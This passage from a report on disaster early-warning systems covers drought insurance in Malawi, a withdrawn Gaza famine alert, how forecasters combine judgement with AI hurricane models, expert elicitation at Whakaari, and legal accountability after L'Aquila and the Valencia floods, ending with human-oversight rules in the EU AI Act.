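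African Risk Capacity's later practice is a partial safeguard. Its *Africa RiskView End of Season Report* (2021) describes checking the model in each insured country at the end of every season, which can correct the next policy but comes late for the current one. Another safeguard is to vary the assumptions one at a time and see how much the result changes. GFDRR (2017), a World Bank disaster-risk facility, tried this on Africa RiskView, with Malawi's maize as one of its cases. Doing this before the policy's sale could have shown that the whole payout depended on which maize the farmers grew.

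Malawi later received at least $14.2 million from ARC after its driest season since 1981, according to Artemis' *Malawi to receive parametric drought insurance payout from ARC*. By then the government had divided its drought insurance among regions, so that a national average would not hide a drought in one region.

### The withdrawn famine alert for northern Gaza

Outside pressure led to the correction of a bad estimate in Malawi, but it can also get a warning removed before anyone has settled whether the warning was wrong. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US Agency for International Development (USAID) funded in 2024, employs analysts to forecast hunger. On 23 December 2024, it published an alert about northern Gaza, where Israeli military operations had cut off most food supplies since October.

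Israel Hayom's *US Ambassador Lew slams agency's Gaza famine report* (2024) gives the alert's central forecast that, if supplies stayed cut off, deaths from hunger and disease would most likely exceed two per 10,000 people a day at some point between January and March. A death rate that high is one of three conditions for famine, the highest level on the international scale of food insecurity.

The next day, the US ambassador to Israel, Jack Lew, called the data "outdated and inaccurate". He said 7,000 to 15,000 civilians remained in the area, not the 65,000 to 75,000 in the alert, according to JNS's *US envoy to Israel slams Washington-funded report alleging famine in Gaza*. FEWS NET removed the alert within hours, Jewish Insider (2024) reported. USAID confirmed that it had asked for the withdrawal, according to PBS's *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning*.

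USAID denied that it had simply followed the ambassador. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aid Groups Express Concern as US Says it Pushed Retraction*, USAID said it had reviewed the alert before publication, found discrepancies in the population figures and asked FEWS NET to explain how they affected the forecast. It said it had raised these concerns before Lew spoke and that FEWS NET had published without resolving them.

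FEWS NET's officials did not answer the Associated Press's questions, but FEWS NET had already written in the alert that its conclusion would hold even if only 10,000 people remained. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, told Common Dreams that the withdrawal defeated the purpose of having experts who work free of political considerations.

The population figure matters, but less than the dispute suggests. The famine condition is a death rate, so it can apply to a population of any size. Two deaths per 10,000 people per day means 14 daily deaths among 70,000 people and two among 10,000. However, the same few truckloads of food would provide seven times as much per person for 10,000 people as for 70,000. FEWS NET therefore needed to test its forecast against a smaller population, and it did so down to 10,000, which covers most of Lew's range but not the lowest part. The network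 had also been revising its own count, since its November alert had put the population at 75,000 to 95,000 (FEWS NET (2024)).

This kind of disagreement is a good reason to correct an alert. FEWS NET could have added the lower range, shown what it implied and left the warning in place. USAID's account suggests that it had asked for something similar before publication. After publication, however, USAID asked for the alert to be removed, and aid agencies lost the forecast along with the disputed number. Al Jazeera's *Retraction of US Backed Gaza Famine Report Draws Anger Scrutiny* (2024) reports that, according to a note on the network's website, an updated alert was expected in January, the first month of the period for which the original had forecast deaths above the famine level.

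## What human judgement adds and when it makes forecasts worse

A forecaster who receives a model's output can accept it, adjust it or set it aside. This involvement often improves the warning, as WMO assumes in its principle that experts remain responsible for evaluating AI outputs. But in many experiments, and in recent forecasts of hurricane paths, people working with AI have done worse on average than the AI alone.

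### The case for keeping a forecaster

People know things that a model's inputs leave out. Dan Brown, who heads operations at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that an algorithm can give the probability of a track but does not use live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure. This argument weakens whenever developers add another source of data to a model. It is stronger for facts that nobody records in a usable form, such as a blocked road to a shelter.

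People can also weigh the harm of a missed flood against the harm of a needless warning, which is usually smaller. But they can do this when they choose the warning threshold, and then apply the same threshold to every forecast. If a forecaster adds their own safety margin to a threshold that already includes one, the service will warn more often than intended.

When hazards change, the main argument for human judgement is that people can reason from causes. After the Noto earthquake, for example, Japanese officials lowered landslide thresholds before any storm had hit the slopes. But such reasoning can also lead a forecaster to lower a threshold that was right.

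### How people spoil a good forecast

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for other evidence. It can lead a forecaster to issue a false warning because the software recommended it, or to miss a real danger because the software raised no alarm. Missing a danger is the more likely error when a slope has weakened since developers fitted the model.

The opposite error is to override a forecast that was right. Suppose a model correctly predicts "flood" or "no flood" on 80 out of 100 difficult days, and a forecaster reverses its prediction on 20 of them. If the forecaster picks those days at random, the reversals will typically spoil 16 correct forecasts and fix four wrong ones, so the total falls from 80 correct to 68. To break even, the forecaster would have to fix 10 wrong forecasts with those 20 reversals, two and a half times as many as expected by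 chance.

Improving on a model's forecasts by reversing some of them is harder when the model is better. If the model is right on 95 days out of 100, the forecaster has to find its errors at ten times the rate expected by chance to break even. Reversing 20 forecasts would make the results worse, because at most five of those reversals could correct an error. A forecaster whose adjustments improved an old model's forecasts may therefore make a better model's forecasts worse by working in the same way.

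People are also inconsistent. Two forecasters may read the same radar image differently, and fatigue may change how a forecaster reads it. This random variation lowers accuracy on average. A formula gives the same answer for the same data, but it also repeats its mistakes until somebody changes it.

### What experiments on people and AI have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and together they gave 370 comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is essentially

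g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

with a small correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that the combination did better by half of the usual spread in scores.

Combinations of people and AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen result from the combination would beat one from the better of the two alone about 44% of the time.

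The kind of task made a difference. When participants chose between fixed options, as forecasters do when deciding whether to issue a warning, g was −0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, g was +0.19, but with only 34 comparisons this gain could be due to chance. Forecasters do both kinds of work, so the same AI might help them write a warning but make their decisions about whether to issue it worse.

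The results differed most according to whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that gave people the same kind of AI help on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is what weather services usually mean by a human in the loop.

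Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, draw on 420 papers about generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g of 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, combinations did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (g of −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain. Even so, a similar result from different experiments makes the earlier one more credible.

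Neither analysis rules out effective combinations of people and AI. Results varied widely between experiments, and the 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a reliable gain. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers, few of whom had received daily feedback for years, as hurricane specialists do. Experienced forecasters may be better than these participants at knowing when to distrust a model. The best available evidence on this is the published scores of a forecasting service that uses AI every day.

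### The National Hurricane Center's forecasts against the AI

NHC forecasts the track (path of the centre) and intensity (strongest sustained wind) of storms in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. While a storm is active, it issues a forecast every six hours for up to five days ahead. According to Brown, NHC began using AI models in operations in late June 2025, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which automatically blend several models.

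Wallace Hogsett, then NHC's science and operations officer, said in WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* that the centre and its partners tested the AI tools before using any for operational decisions. Forecasters then began using them during the season as they gained experience. NHC's director, Michael Brennan, says in KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* that the centre also helped Google train the model on its "best track" data, the record of each storm that specialists reconstruct afterwards. NHC therefore maintains the data, verifies the model and issues the forecasts, while Google owns the model. NHC can report a fault but cannot retrain the model itself.

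After each season, NHC scores its forecasts against the best track. The table gives average errors for 2025 from *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Each cell shows the official forecast's error first, then DeepMind's. A nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres, and a knot is one nautical mile an hour.

| Time ahead | Atlantic track (nautical miles) | Eastern Pacific track (nautical miles) | Atlantic intensity (knots) | Eastern Pacific intensity (knots) |
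|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 2 days | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 3 days | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 4 days | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 5 days | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones at most lead times. In the Atlantic, its average error was smaller at every lead time up to four days, and 18% smaller at three days. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was very slightly more accurate for the first day, but DeepMind was more accurate from 36 hours onwards, with an error 27% smaller at four days.

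The official forecast had smaller intensity errors than DeepMind at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. In the Atlantic, the two were nearly even. Of the eight lead times that NHC scores, the official forecast had the smaller error at four and DeepMind at three, and they tied at one. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) says DeepMind had the better Atlantic intensity forecasts across most periods, but NHC's published errors do not support that.

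These averages cover one season, and the forecasts are not independent because many concern the same storm. The comparison includes only 59 five-day forecasts for the Atlantic and 49 for the Pacific. DeepMind's model was unavailable for the first storms of the season, so the comparison leaves out Hurricane Erick. Official forecasts badly underestimated Erick's rapid strengthening before it hit Mexico, so including it could have reduced the official lead on Pacific intensity. That September, Google updated the software that locates storms in the model's output, so the scores combine results from two versions of that software.

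DeepMind's model kept its lead in track forecasting in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports preliminary figures compiled through 6 September by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. In those figures, the model beat the official five-day track forecast by up to 30% across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, and the two were about level on intensity. A model that comes first among a dozen in one season may have been lucky, but luck is a poor explanation for leading two seasons in a row.

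The forecasters saw DeepMind's output before they issued their own forecasts, so the official forecast combines the work of people and AI. The track results resemble those of the experiments in which the AI was more accurate than the people, because the forecasters had seen the better forecast and, on average, moved away from it. On intensity, the forecasters were at least as good as the AI, and the official forecast matched or beat the AI's.

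### Melissa and Isaias

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, the strongest category, and killed 93 people across the Caribbean by NHC's preliminary count. Models disagreed widely about its path, and the main American physical model wrongly predicted that the storm would turn away before reaching Jamaica. Reinhart, in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, reports that NHC's forecast four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles, and that DeepMind's model matched or slightly beat the official forecast in track accuracy.

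NHC's intensity forecasts were the greater success. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a tropical storm with winds of 40 knots, NHC forecast a Category 4 hurricane of 125 knots over western Jamaica. It later gave nearly three days' notice that Melissa would reach Category 5. KSL attributes that warning largely to DeepMind's projections, but the official intensity errors were smaller than those of all the models up to four days ahead. The forecasters therefore improved on the AI's projections, having recognised which model to believe when others disagreed.

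NHC relied on DeepMind's AI model again for Hurricane Isaias, the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026. In its first advisory, on 6 October, NHC forecast a Category 2 hurricane on a track close to the AI model's. Most physical models predicted a weaker storm hitting Louisiana or Mississippi. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 hurricane. It killed at least four people and cut power to more than 670,000 customers, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026).

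*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) cites a study by HurriLab, which Hogsett founded after leaving NHC. Three days ahead, DeepMind predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the European and American physical ensembles predicted it at least 24 hours too late. A forecaster who had insisted on the familiar models would have given people in Florida less warning and prepared others for a storm that went elsewhere.

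The AI was again weaker on intensity. Brennan said in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that DeepMind did worse than NHC's blended forecast for Isaias, and Infobae puts the official forecast's advantage at 20 to 40%. According to Infobae, Brennan also said that DeepMind did poorly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific.

Simon matters for judging the Isaias decision because forecasters who trust a model for its record issue the same forecast as those who trust it out of habit, and the difference appears only when the model fails. NHC had reasons for its choice: DeepMind had a good record, the physical models kept changing from one run to the next, and forecasters knew what data Google had used for training. But the meteorologist Michael Lowry told KJZZ that nobody knows why the AI models get a forecast right or wrong. Without that knowledge, it is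 hard to spot another case like Simon in advance.

### What the forecasters add to an automatic blend

Brennan defends the official forecast as a consensus of the best models, but a formula can also produce a consensus. NHC's leading automatic blend, HCCA, weights models by their past performance and corrects their usual errors. A fair measure of the forecasters' contribution is therefore how much they improve on HCCA.

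In 2025, NHC forecasters improved on HCCA, particularly for intensity. Three days ahead in the Atlantic, the official intensity error was 14.6 knots, compared with 17.7 for HCCA, and the official track forecast was about 7% better. But forecasters could consult DeepMind's model for most of that season, and NHC did not add it to any of its consensus aids until 2026. Part of the forecasters' advantage may therefore have come from seeing a better model rather than from judgement. According to Local 10, by early September 2026 HCCA had the best intensity forecasts of the season so far, ahead of both DeepMind and the official forecast.

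Some blends now include DeepMind, so a forecaster who sees DeepMind and a blend agree may count the same evidence twice. NHC could guard against this by also calculating the blend without DeepMind.

Human forecasters had a clearer advantage with storms that strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. Cangialosi and colleagues found that from 2023 to 2025, official forecasts caught more of these cases than the models available in real time and had a better balance of hits, misses and false alarms. According to Local 10, DeepMind's ensemble was the best tool in 2025 for predicting this strengthening two to three days ahead, but performed poorly at shorter range. This suggests that the AI could be used to identify possible cases days ahead, while specialists use aircraft and satellite data to decide whether the strengthening is starting.

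Specialists also noticed a fault that a seasonal score alone would not explain. ECMWF's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025 but had no skill on intensity. Its training data came from a reanalysis too coarse to contain a hurricane's strongest winds. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction to the output of its single AI forecast. When applied to the storms of 2025, the correction cut the intensity error to about a third of its original size. To fix the error without building a new model, the developers had to know which part of the forecast was wrong and why.

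### Steady forecasts and slow corrections

NHC deliberately gives up some accuracy for consistency. Officials cannot order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and order it again, so forecasters wait to see whether a shift in the models lasts before they follow it fully.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a forecaster always moves the official forecast halfway from its last position to the model's new one. If the model shifts the landfall 200 kilometres east and stays there, the official forecast moves 100 kilometres at once, 150 after six hours and 175 after 12. If the shift was real, the official forecast is therefore still 25 kilometres short after 12 hours. If the shift was an error and the model returns to its old position in the next run, the public never saw more than half of it. NHC's specialists use judgement instead of a fixed fraction, but they also have to choose between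 limiting the effect of model errors and responding quickly to real shifts.

Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, shows how a forecast's accuracy and usefulness can differ. DeepMind's forecasts had by far the smallest average track error, but they jumped erratically before stabilising. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner and with more consistent timing. Human forecasters do not always have the advantage, though. For Isaias, Brennan told KSL that the AI models had been more consistent than the physical ones.

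Steadiness can also become a habit that hides a changing hazard. According to KSL, NHC used to raise its intensity forecasts in steps as a storm strengthened, so the official forecast often lagged behind the storm. As rapid strengthening became more common and the models improved, forecasters in effect recalibrated themselves and began to predict high peaks from the start. A service may find it harder to notice when a habit is out of date than when a model is, because an unwritten habit has no version number or training period.

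### Structured judgement, step by step

Structured judgement is expert judgement collected by a fixed procedure, recorded and later scored. It reduces deference and inconsistency, and still lets experts use knowledge that no model includes. Most versions share the steps below.

Suppose an earthquake has shaken the slope above a town, and the weather service asks three geologists for the probability that the slope has weakened. Each geologist first writes down an estimate and the reasons for it without seeing the others', so that the most senior person can't set the answer. If a model also produces a probability, the geologists should record their own before seeing it, so that the service can later compare the estimates with and without the model.

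The geologists then discuss why their estimates differ. One may have seen cracks that the others missed, or two may have understood "weakened" differently. The purpose is to share evidence, and nobody has to agree. Afterwards each geologist revises their estimate in private, so they can change their mind without appearing to give way.

The organiser decides how much weight to give each expert's estimates by setting test questions whose answers are known or soon will be, such as how much rain preceded a landslide in a neighbouring valley. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, experts answer with ranges. If a geologist gives ten ranges, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value, about nine should contain it. If only four do, the geologist is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated person would do that badly about once in 7,000 tests. The method gives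 more weight to experts whose ranges are both reliable and narrow.

Finally, the organiser combines the estimates by multiplying each probability by its weight and adding the results:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

If the revised estimates are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the pooled probability is 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.21. With equal weights, it would be 0.33.

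That difference matters only if it changes the decision. In the earlier example of a possibly weakened slope, lowering the threshold was the better choice if the probability of weakening was above about 9%. All three geologists' estimates are higher than that, so the service can lower the threshold without settling their disagreement. If each needless evacuation cost four times as much, the cut-off would be about 29%. The service would then lower the threshold if it weighted the geologists equally, but keep it if it used the weights from the test.

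The weights are least trustworthy after a baseline shift, because test questions usually draw on past events and so reward knowledge of how the slope used to behave. The geologist who says 0.6 may have scored worst on the test but be the only one who has walked the slope since the earthquake. If the first and third geologists exchanged weights, the pooled probability would be 0.46. An organiser can reduce this problem by including test questions about recent changes, and by publishing each geologist's estimate and reasons next to the pooled figure so that officials can see the outlier.

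Three people can complete the procedure in an afternoon, which is quick enough to set a provisional threshold or review one before a rainy season. But it is too slow for an earthquake alert, and a hurricane forecaster could not repeat all of it every six hours.

### Volcanologists and a machine at Whakaari

Whakaari/White Island is an active volcano off the coast of New Zealand that tourists used to visit. GNS Science, the country's geological research institute, monitored it and set a public alert level from 0 to 5 to describe its current state. The institute also used structured judgement to decide whether staff could safely do fieldwork. Members of the monitoring team estimated the probability of an eruption over a coming period, and the institute combined their estimates.

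GNS Science raised the alert level for Whakaari from 1 to 2 on 18 November 2019, after its volcanologists recognised that the volcano had become more restless. Level 2 is the highest level for a volcano that is restless but not erupting. Tours continued, and 47 people were on the island when the volcano erupted on 9 December. Of those, 22 died.

One eruption is too little evidence to judge whether a probability was well calibrated, but this one does show the limits of an estimate that covers several weeks. For illustration, if experts put the chance of an eruption at 10% over four weeks and the risk is spread evenly, the chance on any one day is about 0.4%. Such an estimate may be enough to keep staff off the island, but it does not help a tour operator identify which days are more dangerous.

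In *Automatic precursor recognition and real-time forecasting of sudden explosive volcanic eruptions at Whakaari, New Zealand*, Dempsey, Cronin and colleagues (2020) argued that people updated the existing alert systems too slowly. They trained a machine-learning model on tremor, the continuous shaking that instruments record at a volcano. The model looks for patterns that came before past eruptions, including bursts of energy lasting about four hours. In tests that left one eruption at a time out of the training data, it would have given warning of four of the five eruptions, including at least four hours' warning in 2019. That could have kept the afternoon's visitors off the island if someone had been ready to cancel the tours.

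The claim is based on only five eruptions, of which the model detected four, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The researchers also built the model after the 2019 eruption, when they already knew what they wanted it to detect. Leaving an eruption out of the training data reduces this problem but does not remove it, because they still chose the method knowing about all five eruptions.

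False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a model raises ten alerts a year at a volcano that erupts every two years. Even if it never misses an eruption, only one alert in 20 will be right. Cancelling tours unnecessarily 19 times may be well worth it to avoid deaths, but the operators and officials who act on the alerts must accept that in advance, or they will begin to ignore the alerts.

The volcano can change as well. An eruption may open or block the paths that gas and steam take to the surface, so that a different kind of tremor precedes the next eruption. Volcanologists who study gas, heat and the shape of the vent might notice the change, while a model that uses only tremor data would keep forecasting as before. GNS Science could include such a model in its structured judgement as one more estimate, after the volcanologists had written down their own. But five eruptions are too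 few to show how much weight the model deserves or to score the volcanologists' own forecasts.

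## Who answers when a warning fails

When a warning fails and people die, a court may have to decide who should have prevented the deaths. That is difficult if the cause was a failure to recalibrate a model or threshold. In many countries, failing to act is a crime only if the person had a duty to act. If nobody had the duty to recalibrate, there may be nobody to convict, and suspicion can fall on whoever was on shift.

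### Four failures and the roles behind them

The people who run a warning system may not notice that the hazard has shifted. The verifier, who scores the forecasts, is best placed to see the change. But if landslides below the threshold were never recorded, the data steward is at fault, because the verifier could not have counted them. Sometimes nobody is assigned to check, as with the maize in Malawi's drought insurance, and then the people who designed the arrangement are responsible.

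Someone may also notice the shift without anyone acting on it. Suppose a forecaster reports in March that the model's forecasts for one river are too low, and the model owner leaves the report on a list until the river floods in November. The model owner is responsible if the report reached them. If the forecaster only mentioned the problem to a colleague, the owner can truthfully say they didn't know about it.

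The model owner who chose a wrong correction and the verifier who passed it are responsible for it. It is fairer to judge them by what they knew at the time and whether they checked it than by the outcome. Lowering a threshold because of a 30% chance that a slope has weakened can be the right decision even if the slope turns out to be sound.

Finally, the forecast may be correct but the warning issued late. The issuing authority is responsible for that delay. If an official received the warning in time and did nothing, that official is responsible for failing to act.

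One disaster can involve several of these failures, and a timestamped log helps separate them. Suppose a river reached the correct warning level at 2 p.m. and the outdated threshold at 4 p.m., and the warning went out at 5 p.m. The outdated threshold accounts for two of the three lost hours, and the delay in releasing the warning accounts for the third.

### The L'Aquila earthquake trial

In early 2009, a long series of small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila, in central Italy. On 31 March the national civil protection department brought experts to the city to assess the danger. Shortly before they met, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the small earthquakes were releasing energy. This was wrong. About 2,800 earthquakes of magnitude 4 release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.3, and a series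 of small earthquakes slightly raises the chance of a large one. An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April and killed more than 300 people.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six experts with manslaughter and negligent injury, accusing them of assessing the risk superficially and reassuring the public. Prosecutors did not accuse them of failing to predict the earthquake, which nobody could have done. Relatives testified that people who usually went outdoors after a tremor had stayed inside that night because of what they had heard.

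In October 2012, the court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. Luciano Maiani, the physicist who then led Italy's commission on major risks, resigned in protest. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in November 2014. It held De Bernardinis responsible for the reassurance but reduced his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld that judgment in November 2015.

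Of the four failures, this one is closest to a wrong correction, because officials had noticed the change in the hazard but De Bernardinis then moved the public's estimate of the danger in the wrong direction. The appeal court acquitted the experts largely because it treated assessing a risk as separate from announcing it. Even a careful assessment would have given a low probability of a large earthquake, so the disaster alone could not prove that the experts' assessment was negligent.

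### The Valencia flood and the late alert

On 29 October 2024, flash floods hit the Spanish province of Valencia. The national weather service had issued a red warning that morning. The regional government sent its alert to mobile phones at 8:11 p.m., after water from the Poyo ravine had filled streets, garages and ground floors, according to Infobae's *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (2026). The official death toll in the case is 233.

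Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, a judge in the town of Catarroja, is leading the criminal investigation. In early orders that La Marea (2025) quoted, she wrote that the alert was late and its content wrong, and that the deaths, unlike the material damage, were avoidable. In March 2025 she summoned Salomé Pradas, the regional minister responsible for emergencies at the time of the flood, and Pradas' deputy, Emilio Argüeso, as suspects in negligent homicide and negligent injury. Pradas and Argüeso are still the only suspects, and nobody has stood trial yet.

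The technology did not cause the delay. Diari València's *Catarroja Judge Upholds Handwriting Test for Salomé Pradas in DANA Management Case* reports that a technician validated the alert in 2 minutes and 35 seconds. The judge believes that a message telling people to move to higher floors could have gone out at 5:20 p.m., almost three hours earlier than it did. Officials spent part of that time consulting lawyers, debating whether to tell people to stay indoors and revising the Valencian text. Pradas maintained that technicians were responsible for the message. *La causa de la dana estrecha el cerco sobre Mazón* (Ballester, 2026) describes video from the coordination centre in which she gave instructions about the message's content. The judge considers that this flatly contradicts her defence.

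The alert's wording may have mattered as much as its delay. In October 2026 the judge found clear indications that the two officials could have prevented the deaths in La Torre, a district of the city of Valencia. She thinks an instruction to go upstairs could have saved lives there if it had gone out before 8:57 p.m., according to Infobae's *La jueza de la dana asegura que Pradas y Argüeso podrían haber* (2026). The actual alert went out at 8:11 p.m. but advised people only to avoid travelling, so on her reasoning, better wording at that time might have been enough in La Torre. A discarded draft told people to stay at home, but in November the judge described staying put as the wrong measure for ground floors and garages, according to Marco (2026), in *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"*.

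Nobody took charge of the river data either. Emergency staff testified that they had assumed the river authority, which was in the meeting, would report any rise in flow. The authority said that interpreting the data was the emergency staff's job. Its president, Miguel Polo, acknowledged that he had given no warning although it was his task, according to El Español's *La causa judicial de la dana* (2026).

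The judge has nevertheless named few suspects. She declined to prosecute Polo because the authority had emailed its data, which anyone could also look up online. She also declined to prosecute three senior emergency officials, writing that charges "cannot be based exclusively on the composition of the regional administrative structure", according to Ara's *The DANA judge accuses Pradas and Argüeso of "botched negligence"*.

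She did try to add Carlos Mazón, the region's president on the day of the flood. The regional high court refused unanimously in March 2026 and again in April. It held that he lacked a "position of guarantor", the specific legal duty to prevent harm that Spanish law requires for negligent homicide by omission, according to El Cronista. It also questioned whether the late and faulty alert had caused the deaths, and told the judge to establish that link for each death.

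In November the judge used the same test to rule out speculative investigations of local mayors, according to Marco (2026) in *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida*. She is still gathering evidence, including about a failed meeting that the regional government had called to warn of the risk at the Forata dam. The investigation now runs until April 2027 and may be extended again.

The people convicted of a crime may not be the only ones who owe compensation. TodoAlicante (2025) describes a Spanish rule that makes a public administration secondarily liable for damages when its officials commit a crime on duty and the harm results directly from a public service. The region might therefore have to pay even if a court convicts only two people.

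### A person, a power and a decision

AI was not at issue in either case. In both, dozens of people had handled information about the hazard, and the courts looked for someone with the power to decide and a specific act or omission by that person. The Italian courts upheld only the conviction of the official who had spoken on television. The Spanish judge has focused on the two officials who, in her view, commanded the emergency response. Neither Mazón's high rank nor the emergency staff's technical involvement was enough to make them suspects.

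An outdated threshold is hard to handle in this kind of inquiry. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular person had a duty to change it, knew or should have known that it was wrong, and could have saved particular people by correcting it. Showing the last point means reconstructing what would have happened with the correct threshold. Suppose the soil water index on the cracked slope, where the threshold should have fallen from 120 to 90, passed 90 at 2 p.m. and the slope failed at 4 p.m. A corrected threshold would have given two hours' notice. That is enough for a family that needs half an hour to leave but not for a nursing home that needs three hours, so the failure to update the threshold may have caused the family's deaths but not those in the nursing home.

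Investigators can do this calculation only if someone has kept the inputs, the model version and the threshold in force that day. Otherwise, the clearest remaining record may be the time a forecaster pressed "approve".

### The moral crumple zone

M. C. Elish described this danger in *Moral crumple zones* (2019). The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is the Air France crash of 2009, when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and the pilots had only minutes to make sense of a confusing situation.

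A duty forecaster can end up in the same position. Suppose a contractor updates a flood model in spring, but nobody recomputes the thresholds or tells the forecasters. One night the model predicts a river level just below the old threshold, the forecaster issues no warning, and the town floods. An inquiry may attribute this to automation bias, although the forecaster had no way to know that the threshold was set for an earlier version of the model. That night's log does not mention the contractor or the manager who accepted the update.

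The idea should not excuse everyone who works with a complicated system. If Pradas held sole command, as the judge says, she was not a powerless operator. A fair test is whether the person could have changed the outcome with the information and powers they had that day.

### What approval requires

The framework for human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) helps to apply this test. It divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight corrects or stops single outputs, systemic oversight recalibrates, retrains or redesigns the system, and compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. A duty forecaster works in the first layer, but a baseline shift usually needs a repair in the second. The forecaster's report must therefore reach someone with the power to act on it.

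According to the framework, overseers need relevant information that they can notice and interpret, the ability to intervene, and an intervention that is feasible at that moment. A person who approves hazard warnings therefore needs time, information, authority and a fallback.

A forecaster who must approve 40 warnings in ten minutes has 15 seconds for each, which is enough time to check that the form is complete but not that the forecast makes sense. Useful information for judging the forecast includes the model version, when the threshold was set, the model's recent errors on that river, and any fire, earthquake or broken gauge upstream.

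Someone has authority if they can hold, change or issue a warning without first finding a superior, and know that they can. The judge in Valencia wrote that by the time Pradas concluded the decisions were hers, her action was already "late and wrong". The fallback is whatever the forecaster uses after rejecting the model's output, such as a physical forecast or a simple rule based on an upstream gauge. Without a fallback, rejecting the model's output leaves the town with no basis for a warning, so the forecaster will approve almost any output.

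Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other, much as the river authority and the emergency staff did in Valencia. The trials tested whether the template was feasible and useful for planning, not whether it prevents harm, and none concerned a public warning. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

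### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions law, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses and does not include public warnings of floods, storms or earthquakes. A flood model that only informs a public warning is therefore probably outside the high-risk rules.

The same model could fall under them if someone used it differently. The annex covers AI that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, so a flood forecast that ranks villages for rescue crews could qualify. It also covers safety components in the management and operation of the water supply, which might include software that protects a drinking-water reservoir.

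The Act distinguishes the provider of a high-risk system from the deployer, which uses it. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A contractor that sells a flood model is a provider, and the flood service that runs it is a deployer. A service that builds and runs its own model is both.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use and inform the provider if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Article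 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written plan.

Together, these articles would address much of the problem of unnoticed shifts, because the deployer would have to watch for trouble and the provider would have to study the results. But the Act sets no deadline for recalibrating a model that has drifted, and six months of logs may not cover even one flood season.

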